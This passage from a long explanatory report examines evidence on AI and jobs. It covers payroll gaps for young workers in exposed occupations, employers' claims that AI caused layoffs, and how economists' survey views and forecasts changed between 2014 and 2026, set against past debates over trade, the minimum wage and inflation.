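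These unemployment figures capture layoffs well but are a poor measure of whether people are struggling to find first jobs. The household survey classifies unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, so it can't place a graduate who has never had a job in either group.

The affected group is also small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in November 2022. They were therefore at most 5.7% of all workers in the sample. The number of missing jobs is roughly:

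share of all employment × gap = 5.7% × 19% = 1.1% of employment

People without a job generally count as unemployed only if they are looking for one. In the study of commuting zones hit by Chinese imports, fewer than three in ten of the additional people without work were looking for it. Applying that proportion to the affected young people gives a rough estimate of how much the national unemployment rate would rise if none of them found other work.

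| Gap caused by AI | Missing jobs, as a share of employment | Rise in unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19%, all of the payroll gap | 1.1% | 0.3 points |
| 9.5%, half of it | 0.5% | 0.15 points |
| 2%, about as small as the gap in the national survey | 0.1% | 0.03 points |

Even the largest of these increases would have been spread over 43 months, and the unemployment rate often moves by 0.1 or 0.2 points in a single month. The true effect was probably smaller, because employers took on more young people in less exposed jobs. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 in the payroll sample fell by only 1.9%, a loss of less than 0.2% of all jobs in the sample, while most older groups gained jobs.

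A stable unemployment rate is therefore strong evidence against mass displacement, but it shows almost nothing about young workers in exposed occupations. It would be more informative if the same gap spread to workers of all ages, because a 19% gap in occupations that employ half the workforce would mean missing jobs equal to 9.5% of employment, which would be hard to overlook.

### When employers blame AI for layoffs

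Companies increasingly mention AI when they announce job cuts. SIEPR cites a June 2026 news report that AI had become the reason employers gave most often. But employers have reasons to exaggerate its role. Brookings observes that chief executives can take more pride in crediting AI than in admitting they hired too many people after the pandemic. Investors and boards also keep asking managers how they plan to save money with AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has accused companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs.

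A company may also be truthful in blaming AI for layoffs even if AI hasn't taken over the work. According to SIEPR, some companies appear to have cut jobs to free up cash for AI investment, which could happen even if the technology turned out to be useless.

Such statements are still evidence, but weak evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI replaced the workers in a particular layoff. If a company would mention AI 80% of the time when that was true and 40% of the time when it was not, a mention of AI raises the probability only to 33%. Some employers may hide replacement by AI to avoid angering staff and customers, which would make silence uninformative too.

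Payroll records are a better guide, and they show no rise in the rate at which young workers leave exposed jobs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California unemployment claims of more layoffs among exposed graduates, so there could be smaller increases in layoffs without a national wave. Human resources executives told researchers that AI's effect was clearer in jobs companies combined or never filled. Companies rarely announce those decisions, so counts of AI layoffs could miss most of the harm even if they are too high.

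### What the studies support by December 2026

AI had not caused large job losses across the American economy by mid-2026, or across the most exposed Danish occupations by the end of 2024. American payroll records, household surveys and Danish official records all support this, and they have different weaknesses.

It is also fairly certain that young Americans in exposed office jobs have fallen behind others their age. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found a similar pattern by age and industry in government employment records, which are not limited to ADP's customers. It is much less certain how large the national gap is and how closely other countries follow the American pattern.

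Nobody has established how much of that gap AI caused. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the latest results, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their findings descriptive and do not treat any single study as definitive. Given the timing, AI is unlikely to have caused most of the decline in 2022 and 2023. It has more likely than not contributed since 2024, because the gap kept growing after interest rates peaked and the losses were largest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. The gap among young workers was also widest in the states that used Claude most, though those states may differ in other ways.

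None of these studies measures the effect of models released since the summer of 2026. The payroll data end in June 2026, and the Danish records end in December 2024.

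## What economists have said about AI and jobs, 2014 to 2026

In 2014 nearly all prominent American economists agreed that automation had not reduced total employment. In 2026 most were unsure whether AI would raise unemployment, and fewer than one in ten expected it to. They may have become less confident, but pollsters had also changed the question, from the past effects of automation to the possible effects of AI.

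### Four questions about jobs

The longest record comes from the Clark Center's American panel. The Centre for Macroeconomics and the London-based Centre for Economic Policy Research run a similar panel in Europe.

| Date | Panel | Statement or question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | American | Automation has not historically reduced US employment | 34 of 45 agreed, 1 disagreed |
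| 2017 | American | With institutions and job training fixed, robots and AI will substantially increase the number of long-term unemployed | 35% to 40% agreed |
| May 2023 | European | How will AI affect unemployment in high-income countries over ten years? | Most thought an effect unlikely |
| May 2026 | American | AI will substantially increase unemployment rates over ten years | 9% agreed, 25% disagreed, nearly two-thirds were uncertain |

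The wording differs in every row, so the fall from at least 35% to 9% does not show that the American panel became less worried. In 2017, panelists had to assume that governments and schools would not respond, and the statement set no deadline. An economist who expected heavy job losses followed by a good retraining programme could have agreed with the 2017 statement and disagreed with the 2026 one.

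Ilzetzki and Jain's *The impact of artificial intelligence on growth and employment* reports the European panel's answers, given six months after the release of ChatGPT. Most of the panel expected AI to raise global growth from an average of about 4% a year to between 4% and 6%, without affecting employment rates in rich countries. According to VoxEU, Alan Manning pointed out that some of the direst predictions of the previous decade had not come true.

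### Looking back in 2014, looking ahead in 2017

The Initiative on Global Markets (2014), which then ran the American panel, published every vote on the automation statement. Nancy Stokey of Chicago wrote that if the statement were false, "almost no one would be working anymore" after two centuries. Only Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley disagreed, rating her confidence at 9 out of 10.

Oliver Hart of Harvard wrote that displaced workers had "found jobs elsewhere, as theory might predict". Four months earlier, the American Economic Review had published the China study, with evidence that people who lost work to imports often did not find other jobs. Hart could still have been right about workers displaced by machines, but his comment suggests that a finding about trade did not immediately change what economists believed about displacement in general.

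The panel had no such consensus on pay. Fifteen members agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason for stagnant median wages, 13 were uncertain and nine disagreed. Researchers at the Economic Policy Institute also disputed this explanation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Economists*. They found that middle-wage occupations had been shrinking since the 1950s, both in decades when median wages rose and in decades when they fell.

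By 2017 some panelists were citing new evidence. Daron Acemoglu wrote to the Clark Center that recent research had found job losses from industrial robots, though AI might be different. That research included his own work with Pascual Restrepo. Michael Greenstone cited the same work and thought the length of the adjustment was what mattered. David Autor had not yet seen evidence that "this time is different".

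The Clark Center also asked whether the benefits of robots and AI would be large enough that they could be used to compensate the losers. Several panelists stressed the word "could". Angus Deaton of Princeton wrote, "Not that they will", and Anil Kashyap cited Trade Adjustment Assistance as a reason for doubt. Defenders of free trade had long argued that the winners could compensate the losers, but by 2017 many leading economists would no longer offer this as reassurance.

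A single vote can mislead even when the voter is named. Autor misread that statement, so his recorded vote on it was wrong. He had meant to strongly agree, and he added that the losers would almost surely not be compensated.

### Two questions asked twice

In 2023 and again in May 2026, the Clark Center put the same two statements to its American panel. One was that over ten years AI would reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers in advanced countries. The other was that AI would make the returns to education substantially more uncertain.

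The Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026) gives the later results, weighted by confidence. On earnings, 51% agreed or strongly agreed, 36% were uncertain and 13% disagreed. On education, 69% agreed or strongly agreed. The panel was therefore much more willing to predict harm to some skilled workers than a rise in unemployment.

Comments from both years show how some members' reasoning changed.

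| Panelist and subject | 2023 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, earnings | The evidence did not show AI taking over highly skilled tasks | The evidence "outside of coding is scant" |
| Acemoglu, education | Higher education would probably stay protected from AI | AI is creating "huge uncertainty" about jobs, which will affect education |
| Larry Samuelson (Yale), earnings | AI "may depress" the earnings of many skilled workers | AI "will decrease" the earnings potential of many jobs |
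| José Scheinkman (Columbia) | AI would probably take longer than the hype implied to affect many skilled workers | Many sectors affected by AI show lower demand for new workers |
| Judith Chevalier (Yale), education | Returns to specialised training could become more uncertain | The same, with law school as an example |

Scheinkman was forecasting in 2023, but in 2026 he was describing something he thought had already happened. Acemoglu made an exception for coding but kept most of his old argument, including the point that skilled workers can move into other jobs and push the harm onto less skilled workers. He voted "uncertain" on earnings in 2026. Samuelson's change from "may" to "will" suggests greater confidence, though he expected new opportunities in both years.

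The statement on earnings is also easy to agree with, because an economist can do so without believing that skilled workers as a group will earn less. In 2023 Christopher Udry of Northwestern agreed because he thought AI would hurt some specialties and help others, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How Will A.I. Change the Labor Market?* In 2026 Robert Shimer of Chicago agreed for much the same reason.

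The panel's membership also changed. Of the 41 panelists who took part in May 2026, 13 had not answered the earnings question in the Clark Center's 2023 poll, either because they had not yet joined or had skipped it. The panel once invited members to mark old statements they would now answer differently. These "revotes" would help distinguish changes in members' views from changes in membership, but the panel left them out of its published totals.

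### What the uncertain majority may have meant

Panelists are supposed to vote "uncertain" when they know a subject but find the evidence ambiguous, and "no opinion" when they don't know it well enough. Nearly two-thirds of the weighted vote on unemployment in May 2026 was "uncertain", which under these rules means those panelists thought the evidence was still ambiguous. Eric Maskin of Harvard expected AI to eliminate many jobs but did not know how many it would create.

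In comments to the Clark Center, several economists suggested that unemployment may be the wrong thing to measure. Erik Hurst of Chicago wrote that technologies that displace workers have historically lowered labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, rather than raised unemployment. James Stock of Harvard also thought a fall in participation was more likely. Richard Schmalensee expected "a lot of underemployment", and Kenneth Judd of Stanford thought older workers might retire early. Any of them could have expected serious harm without predicting higher unemployment.

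In 2023, half of the panelists who answered the Clark Center's poll *AI and Productivity Growth* were already uncertain whether AI would substantially raise growth.

Hart's view has barely changed in twelve years. In 2017 he thought unemployment might rise at first but perhaps not in the long term. In 2026 he expected "substantial dislocation" but thought people would find other jobs. His forecast resembles economists' pre-2012 view of trade, except that he now expects the dislocation to be large.

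### Sixty-nine economists and three futures

The most detailed forecasts are in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), for which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They also surveyed 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and experts earned $100 an hour.

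Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The final sample included 69 economists, who were younger, more often European and less widely published than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted the results for experience and region. They had invited every member of the Clark Center's American panel, but only two of the 69 were in the group they classed as well-known economists, so the survey and the panel reflect the views of almost entirely different people.

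Respondents gave the probability that AI in 2030 would best match each of three descriptions.

| Progress by 2030 | What AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Write literature reviews like a good PhD student; do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
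| Rapid | Outperform people at most mental and physical tasks; finish years of research in months or days | 14.0% |

A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The descriptions covered what AI could do, so respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly employers would use it.

These are the economists' median forecasts, first for what they actually expected and then on the assumption of rapid progress.

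| | Recent figure | 2030 | 2030, rapid | 2050 | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61% | 59% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Workers' share of national income | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |

The economists' ordinary forecasts stay close to recent trends, even though the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. Their most common explanation was that earlier inventions, such as electricity and the personal computer, spread slowly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some added that power plants and data centres take years to build. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The median economist expected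 6% unemployment even under rapid progress.

But most of the expected job losses do not show up in the unemployment forecast, as Hurst and Stock warned. At 62.6% participation and 4% unemployment, about 60 of every 100 adults have jobs. At 55% participation and 6% unemployment, about 52 would. An economist who expected that drop could reasonably have told the Clark Center that she was uncertain about a "substantial" rise in unemployment.

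Karger and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in participation AI would cause:

1. Under slow progress, the median economist expected 59.2% participation in 2050, compared with 55% under rapid progress. The difference is 4.2 points.
2. About 270 million Americans are aged 16 or over and outside prisons, other institutions and the armed forces. Multiplying by 4.2% gives about 11 million people.
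3. They rounded this to 10 million, because the calculation is rough.

The figure of 10 million assumes that AI eliminates no jobs in the slow scenario. The Congressional Budget Office expects labour force participation to average 62.1% in the late 2040s, nearly three percentage points above the economists' forecast for that scenario. Either the economists expected ageing and other trends to reduce participation more than the CBO does, or they thought even slow AI progress would push people out of work. In the second case, 10 million is too low.

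The economists also predicted which occupations would grow by 2030, and their predictions were unrelated to the exposure scores that most studies of AI and jobs use. They expected that if AI progressed rapidly, the share of workers in skilled trades and industry would fall from about 13% to 8% by 2050, while the share in white-collar jobs would stay at about 20%. Payroll records from 2022 to 2026 instead show young people falling behind in office work. Part of the difference is that rapid progress would also bring capable robots, but many of the economists may have expected AI to repeat the pattern of earlier automation.

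Of the economists, 72% supported retraining for displaced workers and 14% supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public who supported a guarantee. There is some evidence for retraining. Benjamin Hyman and colleagues found that Trade Adjustment Assistance shortened unemployment by more than three months and raised workers' total earnings by over $18,000.

### Why the pace of AI mattered less

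Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. But Karger and colleagues found that their respondents disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive.

Four imaginary economists show how this can happen. Each has to combine her forecast for rapid progress with her forecast for slower progress:

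overall forecast = (chance of rapid progress × forecast if rapid) + (chance of slower progress × forecast if slower)

| | Chance of rapid progress | 2050 participation if rapid | If slower | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 7% | 55% | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| Beth | 20% | 55% | 58.8% | 58.0% |
| Carol | 14% | 58% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| Diana | 14% | 50% | 58.8% | 57.6% |

Anna and Beth disagree about the pace of AI as much as the top and bottom quarters of the real economists do, but their overall forecasts differ by only half a point. Carol and Diana agree on the pace, but their forecasts differ by more than twice as much because they disagree about the effects of rapid progress.

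Economists disagreed widely about how rapid AI progress would affect labour force participation. When Karger and colleagues combined all the economists' answers for 2050 under rapid progress, the middle 80% of the distribution ran from about 45% to 65%. The upper figure would mean a larger share of people working or looking for work than now, while the lower would mean that tens of millions had left the labour force.

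This finding depends on respondents having understood the scenarios the same way. If one economist pictured rapid progress as better chatbots and another as robots in every factory, their disagreement about AI would look like disagreement about economics. Between 11% and 21% of the economists, depending on the question, also gave mathematically inconsistent answers.

### The scenarios and the AI of late 2026

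Some of these capabilities arrived quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) found that the best AI agent could complete only 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard in the month the survey opened. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its model completed 41.3%. The projects include many kinds of work besides software. In software, AI agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is roughly what the survey called slow progress by 2030.

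Parts of the rapid scenario have also happened. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic described how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, although that proof was more complete.

Driverless cars fall short of the moderate scenario. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, but the company had just paused freeway rides nationwide.

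The conditions on cost and reliability matter here. If an agent completes 41% of projects to a professional standard, somebody still has to find the 59% that fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported that the company's agents, working unaided, had a 46% success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours. AI is also not always cheap. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, though that may buy far more than one person's work.

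On a strict reading, AI in December 2026 has passed the slow scenario in software and research but has not fully reached the moderate one. Four years remain until the end of 2030, so a 39% chance of slow progress now looks too high.

If the economists raised the chance of rapid AI progress from 14% to 50% and kept everything else the same, their 2050 participation forecast would fall only from 58.3% to about 56.9%. They could accept that they had badly underestimated AI and still predict a modest effect on jobs, unless they also changed their minds about how employers and workers would respond.

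### "We must act now"

On 13 July 2026, hundreds of economists published an open letter saying that institutions "must act now" on the ways AI could transform the economy and put many people out of work (Associated Press report in ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). Computer scientists and some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed the letter, which began by saying that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" (ABC7 San Francisco, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026).

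Two months earlier, only 9% of the Clark Center panel had predicted a substantial rise in unemployment. The letter does not show that economists had since changed their forecasts. Economists chose whether to sign, so nobody can calculate what share of the profession the signatories represent, and people can support preparing for something they think unlikely. If preparing cost $1 billion and would reduce the damage from mass displacement by $20 billion, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of displacement was above 5%.

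The letter is better evidence about economists' priorities. By July 2026, before anyone had found economy-wide job losses, hundreds of economists thought the risk serious enough to ask governments and other institutions to prepare. By contrast, most economists had not worried about factory towns until researchers measured the damage from Chinese imports.

### Four economists over time

Autor's view of total employment has changed the least. In 2014 he strongly agreed that automation had not reduced total employment, adding "Temporarily yes. Over the long run, no." In 2017 and 2022 he was equally unconvinced of a jobless future. In a Wall Street Journal debate in June 2026, he said that technology "automates", "complements" and also creates, according to MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*

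He has changed his mind more about who might benefit. In 2023 he hoped that AI would help reduce inequality and make a four-year degree less necessary for well-paid work. He was uncertain whether it would raise growth, because it might also "spur social chaos". These forecasts are about pay and society, and don't conflict with his long-held view about the number of jobs.

Acemoglu changed his account of how automation had affected jobs in the past. In 2014 he agreed, with a confidence of 9, that automation had not historically reduced American employment. Three years later he was citing evidence that robots had reduced it. The two statements are compatible, since robots could have reduced employment even if automation as a whole did not, but he had clearly become more worried about job losses.

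He then became one of the best-known sceptics about AI's power. In 2023 he wrote that there was no evidence that firms could use large language models effectively in production, and in 2024 he estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. By May 2026 he thought AI would displace customer service workers and many others in services. He also wrote that "pro-worker" AI could avoid higher unemployment but that companies weren't pursuing it. AI can contribute little to growth and still eliminate jobs if it replaces people without doing the work much better or more cheaply.

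Erik Brynjolfsson seems to have moved the other way, at least in headlines. In 2014 he warned that a small group might capture most of the gains from automation. At a summit in March 2026 he said that if the decline in hiring spread to more jobs, "we're going to see much more striking effects" (Stanford, 2026). Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) quotes him in August as saying there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction".

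His remarks don't show that he changed his mind, although the word "now" in that headline suggests he did. In March he described what would happen if the decline spread. He then published new data showing that the gap for young workers in exposed jobs had widened, and in August he reported that the economy as a whole had not been affected.

In October 2026, Jason Furman, who led President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told Axios that if he had to choose between 20 of the council's staff with current or future PhDs and the AI systems then available, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. Many friends and former colleagues objected. Furman (2026) went further in his reply, *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, arguing that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his staff of thirty-five had done.

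That is a judgement about what AI can already do in one office, not a forecast of how many economists will lose their jobs, because a council with better tools might do more work instead of employing fewer people. Furman wrote that he might be wrong, and that he worried about "certain pockets of the labor market" and about people who denied the risks. He added that AI should not necessarily replace all the work it could, since young economists learn their trade by doing that work.

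## What made revision fast or slow, and what follows for AI

Federal Reserve officials changed their minds about inflation in about eight months, while economists took at least 15 years to change theirs about workers displaced by Chinese imports. If AI destroys jobs, how quickly economists revise their views will depend on what made the first revision so much faster than the second.

### The cases side by side

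| Case | Effect began | First credible estimate | When opinion moved | What economists revised | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery in Britain | Weavers' pay fell after 1806 | None at the time | Ricardo in 1821, but few followed him | Ricardo's belief that machines harm workers only briefly | His opposition to discouraging machines |
| Computers and pay | About 1980 | 1992 | 1990s and 2000s | Which workers lose | Confidence about total employment |
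| Minimum wage | 1992, when New Jersey raised its minimum | 1994 | From the 1990s, still incomplete in 2020–21 | Job losses from modest increases | Fear of very high minimums |
| Chinese imports | 1990s, faster after 2001 | 2012 | About 2016–18 | Size, length and location of losses | Support for free trade |
| Robots | 1990s | 2017 | Unclear | Whether technology can reduce the demand for labour | Confidence about total employment |
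| Inflation | Spring 2021 | Within weeks | November and December 2021 | How long inflation would last | Belief that long-run expectations would stay low |
| Unemployment needed to end inflation | Vacancies fell from 2022 | 2023 | From mid-2023 | How far unemployment had to rise | Belief that tight labour markets can raise inflation |

Some of these dates are rough. The minimum wage is the only case where pollsters asked the same question before and after the evidence arrived, so most of the dates for opinion come from what economists wrote. The minimum wage's effect also had no starting date, so 1992 is just the year of the natural experiment.

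### Why some views changed faster

Late data explain much of the delay over trade, since economists had no credible estimate for more than ten of those 15 years, whereas price indexes come out every month. But fast data were not enough to settle the debate over the minimum wage. Card and Krueger published their study two years after New Jersey's increase, and economists were still split almost evenly a quarter of a century later. Economists also did not always use the data they had. The Pennsylvania study had shown in 1992 that displaced workers lost a quarter of their earnings, but most trade economists did not change their views.

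A good comparison group helped the China research, whose critics reduced the estimated loss of factory jobs but could not eliminate it. Card and Krueger compared only two states and found an effect close to zero. Economists could see that inflation forecasts were wrong without a comparison group.

The speed of revision also depended on how much established theory the new evidence challenged. An economist could accept the damage to furniture towns and keep the whole argument for free trade, but accepting the New Jersey result meant doubting the standard model of how employers set pay. The Economist adds that economists embrace a new idea more readily when it gives them techniques to use. The China study provided such a technique, and Acemoglu and Restrepo used it to study robots within a few years.

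The effect of political stakes is harder to judge. Card stopped working on the minimum wage partly because he had lost friends over the research, who thought he and Krueger were "traitors to the cause of economics as a whole", according to an interview quoted in *Who Said or What Said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2019). Such pressure could slow a revision. But inflation was also a bitter political issue in 2021, and officials still changed their forecasts. Politics probably matters most when the evidence is consistent with two answers.

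Economists revised their views fastest in the only two cases where they had published numerical forecasts with dates. But those forecasts were also the only claims about national figures that the government publishes every month, so we can't tell from these cases whether the deadline or the data did more to change minds.

Seven rows are too few to separate these five explanations properly. Each explanation can be present or absent, which makes 32 possible combinations, so most never appear in the table. The cases are also not a random sample, because writers remember the disputes in which economists turned out to be wrong and rarely write histories of the bad studies that economists rightly ignored. The table can suggest what to watch for with AI, but it can't establish a general rule.

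### Ideology, authority and retirement

The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths are accepted because their opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. They compared the small fields of 452 eminent researchers who died while still active with similar fields whose leading researchers survived.

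After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different earlier research, and wrote a disproportionate share of the most highly cited papers.

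Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to deter outsiders. The stars do not seem to have kept them away by controlling grants or journals. But Azoulay and colleagues measured who published, not what scientists believed, and they warn against applying their findings to fields organised differently from the life sciences. They also note that earlier studies found little evidence that older scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than younger ones.

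Generational change could have contributed to the shift on the minimum wage, which took decades. It can't explain the shift on inflation, which took eight months, too short a time for many economists to retire. Several of the economists who revised their views on trade and technology, including Krugman, Katz and Autor, had helped to develop the old ones.

Even if economists can change their views within their lifetimes, ideology might slow them down. Gordon and Dahl looked for rival camps in the Clark Center panel's answers to 80 questions and found none. They also picked out questions on which free-market economists would probably disagree with economists worried about inequality or market failure. If the panel had contained two such camps, some members would have consistently given the free-market answer, but the pattern was no different from what chance would produce.

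Economists gave 25 percentage points fewer "uncertain" answers, and 8 points fewer answers that contradicted the majority, on questions with a large academic literature than on questions with none. This suggests that economists will agree more about AI as studies accumulate. The minimum wage is an exception. It has one of the largest literatures in economics, yet only 49.3% of economics professors opposed raising it in a survey cited by Bet On It.

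Bryan Caplan, who writes that blog, argues in *Me on Economists' Ideological Divide* that economists agree remarkably well when compared with the general public, but much less when compared only with one another. He also points out that a link between politics and economic views doesn't prove bias, since people may choose their politics because of their economic views.

An experiment by Javdani and Chang avoids that problem. They showed 2,425 economists in 19 countries the same 15 statements by prominent economists, on subjects such as inequality, free markets and globalisation. For each statement, they chose at random whether to name a mainstream economist as the source, a less mainstream one, or nobody.

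Replacing the mainstream name with a less mainstream one lowered agreement by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If answers follow a bell curve, a typical respondent who saw the less mainstream name would agree less than about 60% of those who saw the mainstream one. Removing the name lowered agreement by more than a third of a standard deviation. Yet 82% of the economists said that people should judge a statement only by its content.

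Javdani and Chang conclude that bias explains the results better than a sensible trust in reliable authors on unfamiliar subjects. Specialists responded to the names about as much as everyone else did, respondents were just as confident in their answers when no name was given, and the effect varied greatly with political orientation. Most of the statements were broad opinions, though, and a name may matter less when economists are reading a study with data they can check.

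This is a reason to notice who reports a result about AI. Economists may believe a finding from a famous university too readily and dismiss a sound one from an unknown researcher. They also have good reason to be wary of research by companies that sell AI, so it is hard to tell whether their doubts about a result come from prejudice or reasonable caution.

### Why economists might notice AI job losses sooner

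Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published their first payroll results less than three years after ChatGPT's release, a much shorter wait than for the first China study. Their payroll records are only a month or two old at publication, while the China researchers relied heavily on a census held every ten years. Dozens of other economists are now looking for the same effect with different data.

Some economists started to worry about AI before the employment figures gave them much reason to. In Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), first published by the New York Times, Alex Imas of the University of Chicago says he changed his mind in late 2024, just after OpenAI released a model that could work through a problem step by step. Molly Kinder of Brookings changed hers after trying Anthropic's coding tool and realising that she no longer needed students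 to do basic research for her.

That is a very different order of events from the China shock, when economists had to see the damage before they believed in it. It could shorten the recognition lag considerably, but it could also lead economists to see losses that have not happened, because AI's ability to replace a research assistant does not mean that it has replaced one. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, told the same newspaper that the discussion had focused too much on what the technology can do. She noted that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have switched to computers.

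### Is the China shock the right comparison?

So many economists are watching AI's effect on jobs partly because they remember missing the China shock, but that memory may not be a good guide.

Acemoglu uses the China shock as a warning about AI. In a conversation with the comedian Jon Stewart, transcribed by The Singju Post, he was certain that AI would disrupt white-collar work but unsure how soon. He cited Autor's research on China to show that work had been disrupted in the recent past too. He doesn't expect an immediate upheaval. In June 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that firms could profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term. In August he told Fortune (2026) that AI's advances were real and that people were right to be concerned about future job losses.

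Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, accepts the comparison between AI and the China shock and finds it encouraging. He points out that American unemployment stayed low after China joined the World Trade Organization and that the real value added by American manufacturers rose by 50% between 2001 and 2024 (Rogelberg 2026, *The gains will be substantial*). He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys. He may be right, but economists said much the same about trade before 2012, and we can learn little from his argument about the people AI might displace.

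Autor, who helped to coin the phrase "China shock", said on a podcast that AI would not be "in any sense" a repeat of it. Chinese competition hit particular industries and towns, and was simply bad news for American manufacturers. AI affects certain kinds of work in almost every industry, and many firms will see their productivity rise. But Rogelberg also quotes him as certain that AI will displace workers. His disagreement with Acemoglu is therefore smaller than it sounds. In *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), Autor, Acemoglu and Simon Johnson wrote that AI has a substantial capacity to displace workers and great potential to make their skills more valuable.

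The most detailed comparison, *AI versus the China Shock* by the think tank Economic Innovation Group, concludes that the differences are reassuring. It compares the 5% of American workers most exposed to Chinese imports, about 6 million people, with workers in the occupations that AI could affect most.

| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | Most exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers | 5% | From under 1% to 27%, depending on the definition |
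| Education | Most had no more than a high-school diploma | Most have at least a bachelor's degree |
| Share in the top third of earners | About a third | 43%, on the broadest definition |
| Exposure of the ten most exposed commuting zones, relative to the average zone | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

Well-paid workers lost almost nothing from Chinese competition over the long run, and cities with many graduates coped well. In The New Bazaar's *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026), Adam Ozimek, who co-wrote the analysis, gives Raleigh and San Jose as examples, though both were among the places that Chinese imports hit hardest. He thinks experts who misjudged the China shock have drawn the wrong lesson from it and become too pessimistic about AI.

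The argument about place is strong. A town can absorb a small loss much more easily than a large one, and the Federal Reserve can respond to weak spending across the whole country but not in one county. The argument about education is weaker. The best-paid manufacturing workers made up their losses mostly by leaving manufacturing, and many of the jobs open to educated people elsewhere are office jobs that AI can now affect. Their record shows that graduates adapt well when they have other jobs to move to, but not what happens when the same technology affects those jobs too. Most of the people who have fallen behind so far are also in their early twenties and lack the experience those well-paid workers had.

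Economic Innovation Group also gives arguments against its own view. AI could spread much faster than Chinese imports did, and the share of workers involved is more than five times as large (27% against 5%). It considers such a fast spread unlikely, partly because data centres take years to build. It also argues that interest-rate cuts would work better against a nationwide loss of jobs than they did against a local one. This is true as long as firms meet the extra demand by hiring people rather than buying more AI.

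### What could hide the losses

Job losses spread evenly across places are easier to bear but harder to detect. Suppose imports or AI reduce employment by 1% in the average commuting zone, with each zone's loss proportional to its exposure. If exposure were as concentrated as it was for Chinese imports, the ten most exposed zones would lose 5.8%, or 4.8 percentage points more than average. The ten zones most exposed to AI would lose 1.2%, or 0.2 points more than average. Economists who repeated the China study for AI would therefore be looking for a gap one twenty-fourth the size, even though just as many people had lost work.

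That is why researchers compare occupations instead of places, but their results then depend on the disputed exposure scores. Brookings notes that the most exposed occupations may also change as AI does. Lee (2026), in *Position*, explains why better measures are hard to get. Researchers can count industrial robots, but one AI model may do quite different work for two people with the same job title. AI companies and employers hold most records of actual use and do not log it consistently. Government surveys have falling response rates and come out late. A study that takes two years may describe a technology that firms have already replaced.

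Displacement can also happen without anyone losing a job. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) models AI systems competing with people for vacancies. In the model, employers stop dismissing workers as the cost of AI approaches the cost of a person. After that, AI displaces people only by filling positions they would otherwise have got. This is only a model, but American payroll records show a similar pattern among young workers. According to the New York Times article, new graduates often can't claim unemployment insurance.

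How much could the existing studies have missed? Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, worked this out for studies that had found no clear loss of jobs in exposed occupations:

1. Employed Americans used generative AI for between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours from late 2024 to mid-2026. They said it saved them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours, or a little over a third of the time they spent using it.
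2. If employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment would have fallen by about 0.36% for every 1% of working time spent with AI.
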